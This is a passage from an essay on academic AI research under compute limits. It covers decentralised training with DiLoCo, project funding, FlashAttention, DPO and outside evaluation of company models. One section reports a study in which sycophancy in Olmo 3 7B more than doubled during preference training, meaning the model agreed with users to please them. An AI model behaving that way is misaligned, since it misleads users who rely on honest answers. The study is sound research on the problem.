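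The Apertus model did not reproduce the inserted passages even after 128 repetitions. Its developers credit a training method that leaves scattered tokens out of the loss, so the model is never trained to predict a whole passage. Because the method applied to the entire run, researchers would need to train a second 70-billion-parameter model without it to measure how much it contributed at this size.

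### Training over the internet

Universities could in principle pool computing without sharing a machine, by connecting their GPUs over the internet. In ordinary training, each group of GPUs processes different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then exchange and average these changes after every step. The exchange is quick within a data centre; for example, each GPU in the machine that trained Apertus can send 200 gigabits a second.

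Suppose ten universities jointly train a model with 10 billion parameters, each using eight H100s and a connection of 1 gigabit a second. Computing a training step of 4 million tokens would take about 7.5 seconds. The parameter updates take up 20 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so each university would need 160 seconds to send its own and another 160 to receive the average, leaving the GPUs idle 98% of the time.

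The usual remedy is to exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. It then calculates how far its parameters have moved:

Δᵢ = θ_start − θᵢ

Here θ_start denotes the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θᵢ denotes site i's parameters at the end. The sites average their Δᵢ, update the shared model with the average, and begin the next round from the result. If they exchanged changes every 500 steps, the ten universities would compute for 3,750 seconds and communicate for 320, so they would spend only 8% of the time waiting. Storing each change in 8 bits would halve the wait.

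But the copies become less alike between exchanges, and averaging very different copies may produce a poor model. In DeepMind's experiments, training across eight sites that exchanged changes every 500 steps worked about as well as fully synchronised training, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

Two later projects used related methods to train much larger models. The company Prime Intellect reports that in 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens at sites on three continents. This took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than four H100s provide in a year. In 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B reported that they had trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with participants free to join and leave. They called this the largest run of its kind at the time. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fourteenth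 of Apertus's compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's.

If a hundred groups each pooled four H100s over the internet for a year, they would have 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of what Apertus used. Memory would limit the size of the model they could train, though, because in DiLoCo every site holds the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, four H100s can hold at most 20 billion parameters, while a model the size of Covenant-72B would need at least 15 H100s at each site. Splitting one copy across several sites would reduce the memory each site needs but require far more communication.

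A simpler way to use scattered GPUs is to run a separate experiment at each site, because the sites then don't need to exchange anything during training. This is likely to be more useful than one joint run for a group of universities that wants controlled comparisons of small models. Marin has built a scheduler called Iris to use computing wherever it is available.

### The cost of cooperation

BLOOM had a thousand participants, but later joint projects needed far fewer people. According to the Google Open Source Blog, one person kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter training run going on most days. Marin had ten full-time staff by the time it trained its 535-billion-parameter model.

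A small team still depends on scarce engineering skills. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe faults in the GPU driver, the operating system and the storage, some of which they could fix only with the manufacturers' help. Their tight schedule also limited their research. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve as expected during the cooldown, and they suspect the learning rate was too low. They had not had time to work out how to set it for a model of that size. Because they released the checkpoints, another group with a large enough award could test this explanation.

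Shared runs also require agreement on one design. A researcher who wants to study an unusual architecture gains little from a project that uses a standard one. Planted texts are much easier to accommodate, but they too must be ready before training begins.

### Who pays

The company Stability AI supplied the computing for Pythia. The Marin run relied on computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). An ordinary academic budget could not have paid for training either project's models.

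Marin's public plans and live logs make it difficult for a sponsor to suppress an unwelcome result once a run has started. But they don't guarantee another run, and a sponsor can still favour some projects over others. Public funding is also limited. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for AI, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, so a larger successor would leave less for other users.

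Efficiency gains make open projects less dependent on large gifts. Marin's Snowball model has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that Snowball's base version outperforms the earlier 32-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the compute.

By the rule, Snowball's pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 83,000 GPU-hours at the usual speed. It probably took more GPU-hours than that, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. For an earlier Marin mixture-of-experts model, the theoretical saving over the standard design was 6.7-fold, but the actual saving was 3.6-fold. Even if Snowball's run took twice the estimated GPU-hours, the largest British award would cover it several times over.

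### Models that are already out of date

Open models tend to trail even open-weight models whose developers keep their data secret. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. An engineer at the Swiss company Artificialy told Swissinfo that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. This is one person's estimate, and it compares Apertus with much more expensive models.

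The delay matters little for questions about how pretraining works. Trott's 2025 study of how attention heads develop used Pythia models from 2023, and it could not have used a newer model without checkpoints. Open projects also let researchers check whether older results still hold. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture from Olmo 3, matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. Researchers can compare the two models to see which findings about Olmo 3 depend on its architecture.

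The delay matters more for abilities that come from recent post-training. Feuer writes that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public, and that open software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with what frontier companies use. An open project may therefore match a company's pretraining recipe fairly closely and still produce a model that is much worse at long tasks. Researchers who want to study how such an ability develops during training may have to wait until an open model acquires it.

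## Which phenomena count as important

Sceptics who say that academics cannot study important phenomena seldom say what makes a phenomenon important. A result might be important because it improves the best models, explains how they work, bears on harm to the public, or helps the many people who use smaller models. Academics can afford to do much more of the important research under some of these standards than under others.

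### One result under four standards

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users to please them, which can mislead them. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of sycophancy more than doubled during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The preference data included 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs chosen with the help of GPT-4.1.

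| Standard | When this result would be important | What an academic group can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the best models | Frontier developers have the same problem and the same remedy works | Whether the remedy works in open models |
| Explains how they work | Similar data has the same effect in other models | The cause, where the data and training stages are public |
| Bears on harm | Many people rely on models that agree too readily | How often any model open to queries does this, but not why a closed one does |
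| Serves users of smaller models | People use Olmo 3 7B or train on similar data | Both the behaviour and its cause |

The sceptic's conclusion is most plausible under the first standard. It is false under the fourth, because someone who runs Olmo 3 7B wants to know about that model, whether or not the finding holds for a larger one.

For some users, the main obstacle is a lack of training text rather than computing. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) wrote in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that machine translation was still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages for this reason. Collecting that text depends more on local linguists and speakers than on GPUs.

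### Raffel's argument and the case against it

Raffel accepts the sceptics' two usual starting points, that many methods matter less as models grow and that many fail when someone reimplements them elsewhere. Neither observation is new to him. When he was a PhD student, more than ten years ago, a visiting Google researcher said essentially that new deep-learning methods made no difference with enough data and computing.

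Raffel denies that this makes small-scale work irrelevant. Matching a result at lower cost is valuable in itself, and researchers on tight budgets sometimes have to invent methods that later work at scale. His laboratory has often chosen projects because companies would have no use for them. One programme aimed to let scattered communities build powerful models together, and a former colleague at Google called it a very suitable academic project for that reason. He does not object to academics who want to improve frontier models, but suggests they consider whether they could do so more effectively in industry. Under the first standard, then, he concedes much to the sceptics.

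A critic could reply that research should concern systems people will use, whoever profits from them. Critics usually cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit more computing eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) add that better algorithms and architectures are mostly useful in very large experiments, which academics cannot run. If they are right, a small group may work for years on a design that the rest of the field is about to abandon.

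In machine translation, for example, researchers in the 2000s often improved small systems by adding knowledge of grammar, according to Saphra and colleagues. Google tested the promising ideas at industrial scale, but its system remained a table of phrases until the company retired it. Saphra and colleagues conclude that this research produced no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics. Google did try the academics' ideas, so this outcome is hard to dismiss as prejudice against them.

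But relevance to today's best system is a poor guide to which research will last. In 2016 Google announced that it had switched to neural translation, so years of work on its phrase-table system, the leading one of its day, became obsolete, like the academic work on grammar. Researchers had used a neural network in a translation system in 2006, but the idea took almost a decade to catch on.

The critic's point still applies to models that exist only for research, such as a network with 4 million parameters. Raffel's defence covers a method that a small company can use, so researchers who study such models need some other reason to think their results hold elsewhere.

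Some complaints from industry are about the quality of academic work more than its scale. After moving to industry, Welsh (2016) wrote in *academics we need to talk* that some academics "totally botch" research meant to be relevant to industry. He was discussing computer science in general, and he also praised academics whose unconventional ideas inspire companies.

### A gap in scale that closed

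Saphra and colleagues also use machine translation to argue that gaps in scale can be temporary. In 2005, Franz Och of Google showed at a workshop that translation quality rose with the amount of training text. His largest system was trained on well over a trillion words, using more than a thousand processor cores. One of the paper's authors was there and remembers academics worrying about their grant applications and students worrying about their dissertations.

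Large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for several years. Open-source tools and collaborations between small laboratories narrowed the gap, and in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly. KenLM, a program for building and using language models efficiently, was decisive. It also helped that well-funded researchers had looked for quicker gains elsewhere, since each further step in quality required twice as much text.

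Faster hardware explains only part of this. If computing power for a given price doubled every two years, it grew 16-fold between 2005 and 2013, which alone would not have made a thousand cores' worth of computing affordable for an ordinary group.

The present gap is much larger. Four H100s would need about ten thousand years to complete the largest known training run. Even if frontier runs stopped growing and hardware doubled in speed every two years, it would take about 27 years to reduce that time to one year. Saphra and colleagues noted in 2023 that the computing used for large models was growing much faster than hardware was improving, and warned that history does not always repeat itself.

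Their argument works better for a model of fixed ability. BERT was out of reach for many small laboratories when Google released it in 2018, but by 2021 it ran on a laptop. Academics can expect today's frontier abilities to become affordable too, but by then frontier models will probably be more capable.

### What two academics advised in 2023

Togelius and Yannakakis, who both work on AI for games, listed 13 strategies for academics who felt they could no longer compete. The first is to give up on high-impact work and the last is to join a company. They are frank about the drawbacks:

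- Renting more computing helps with one experiment, but most experiments fail the first time. Large projects also fit badly with PhD programmes, in which each student needs papers as first author.
- Toy problems are cheap but attract less attention and perhaps less funding, and language is hard to scale down beyond some limit.
- Fine-tuning public models saves time but may work poorly in fields far from their training data.
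- Unfashionable topics have less competition, but leading conferences may reject the papers. The two professors had helped to build a field around generating game content automatically, which later proved useful for training reinforcement-learning agents.
- Start-ups and partnerships with companies bring more computing, but investors want products and companies may restrict publication.

Their article also contains several expectations that we can now check:

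| Expectation in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| The computing gap will keep growing | Correct for company budgets. For single training runs it is less clear, since no published estimate exceeds Grok 4's from July 2025. |
| Small models will become much more important | Largely correct. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card have matched frontier models at most a year old. |
| Academics will share more and larger open models | Correct. Apertus used about 17 times as much compute as BLOOM. |
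| Academics can't count on regular papers at top conferences | Too pessimistic. Industry produced only about a fifth of the papers on large models at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. |
| Research grants can't pay for experiments costing hundreds of thousands of dollars | Out of date where governments award computing time. |

Their example of the last point was an agent that learned to play Minecraft in nine days on 720 GPUs, or about 156,000 GPU-hours. The largest British award provides nine times as many hours, on much faster chips.

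However, academics who work with small models still depend on other people's models. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters whose post-training began with distillation. At each token, it learned to match a "teacher" model's 32 most likely continuations. A group that uses this method needs a good teacher, which someone else has usually paid to train.

### Two small experiments that spread

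Academic work can be relevant to leading systems. Large developers have adopted FlashAttention and direct preference optimization (DPO), methods that university teams had tested only on small models.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, made the attention operation faster without changing its result. Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so a text of N tokens requires a table of N × N scores. Ordinary software writes this table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, and the processor spends much of its time waiting. FlashAttention avoids this in four steps:

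1. It divides the calculation into blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip itself.
2. For each block it computes the scores and keeps only their maximum, m, and a running total, ℓ, which it needs to turn scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. When a new block arrives, it rescales the earlier total: ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + e^(m_block − m_new) × ℓ_block.
4. It writes only the finished output to main memory. If training needs the scores again, it recomputes them.

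In a test with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, FlashAttention increased the arithmetic by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. In the largest language-model experiment, training GPT-2 medium took 6.9 days on eight A100s, compared with 11.5 days using Nvidia's Megatron-LM software. The 6.9-day run used about 1,300 GPU-hours, which is well within an academic budget.

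PyTorch, a software library that companies and universities use to build neural networks, has included FlashAttention since 2023. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their attention code, so it is harder to document which frontier models use FlashAttention. The method was a good candidate for transfer to larger models because it computes the same result as ordinary attention, so using it can't reduce their accuracy. However, programmers may have to rewrite the code for each new type of GPU.

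DPO was a riskier bet, because it changes what a model learns. It simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by a team at Stanford, uses the fact that the ideal solution to this problem has a known form:

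π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, r(y) is its reward, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β × log Z

Z is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels when we compare their rewards. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model:

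loss = −log σ(β × log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − β × log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)))

The preferred answer is y⁺, the rejected one is y⁻, and σ converts any number into a probability. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the preferred answer has a 50% chance of winning. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, that chance rises to 61%.

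The Stanford team tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the lack of larger tests as a limitation of the original paper. Meta later used DPO for its Llama 3 models, which have up to 405 billion parameters. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta found that DPO needed less computing at large scale than the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm and performed better.

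DPO is now a standard technique. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one of three key methods in modern post-training. OpenAI offers it to customers, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. This doesn't show whether OpenAI uses DPO for its own models. The sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B arose during a DPO stage, so the small academic experiment behind DPO has also helped create a subject for research on harm.

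These two cases are well known because they succeeded. Companies seldom announce that they tried and dropped an academic method, and most of the Transformer modifications that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful benefit. The two successes show that small academic experiments sometimes matter to large developers, but not how often.

Experiments that rarely succeed might still be worthwhile, even by industry's standard. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the GPT-2 medium run would cost about $3,100. Saving 1% of the estimated $490 million cost of Grok 4's training run would pay for more than 1,500 such experiments, not counting salaries.

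### Who can check the largest models

Outsiders can lose the ability to examine companies' models even if the companies adopt good academic methods to build them. Besiroglu and colleagues expect universities to play a smaller part in critical evaluation as companies build more of the influential models. They doubt that companies have enough reason to fill the gap. Customers struggle to judge the risks of AI, some of the harm falls on society, and thorough testing can delay a product while a competitor releases its own.

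Companies have one advantage as evaluators because they can observe how a product behaves with real users at scale, but academics are freer to publish unwelcome findings. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. After that paper, Google reportedly dismissed an employee who had helped write it.

Academics also release their code more often. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that about 81% of purely academic teams released their code. Their statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for all-industry teams. The sample is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

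Outsiders can still query a company's model, or study its weights if they are public. The greater loss is that fewer independent people know from experience how large training runs work and could challenge a company's account of one. Some strategies that Togelius and Yannakakis suggest would make this worse. A professor who gets computing power through a joint post or partnership with a company gains that experience but becomes less independent of the company.

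Besiroglu and colleagues propose third-party audits and "structured access", which lets approved researchers study a model without receiving a copy. They leave open how to choose those researchers fairly. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 have much of the access proposed for outsiders, but the companies chose them. Besiroglu and colleagues also want public computing programmes to favour research on safety and on how large models work. A university group with computing time from such a programme could test an evaluator's published explanation on an open model without asking the company's permission.
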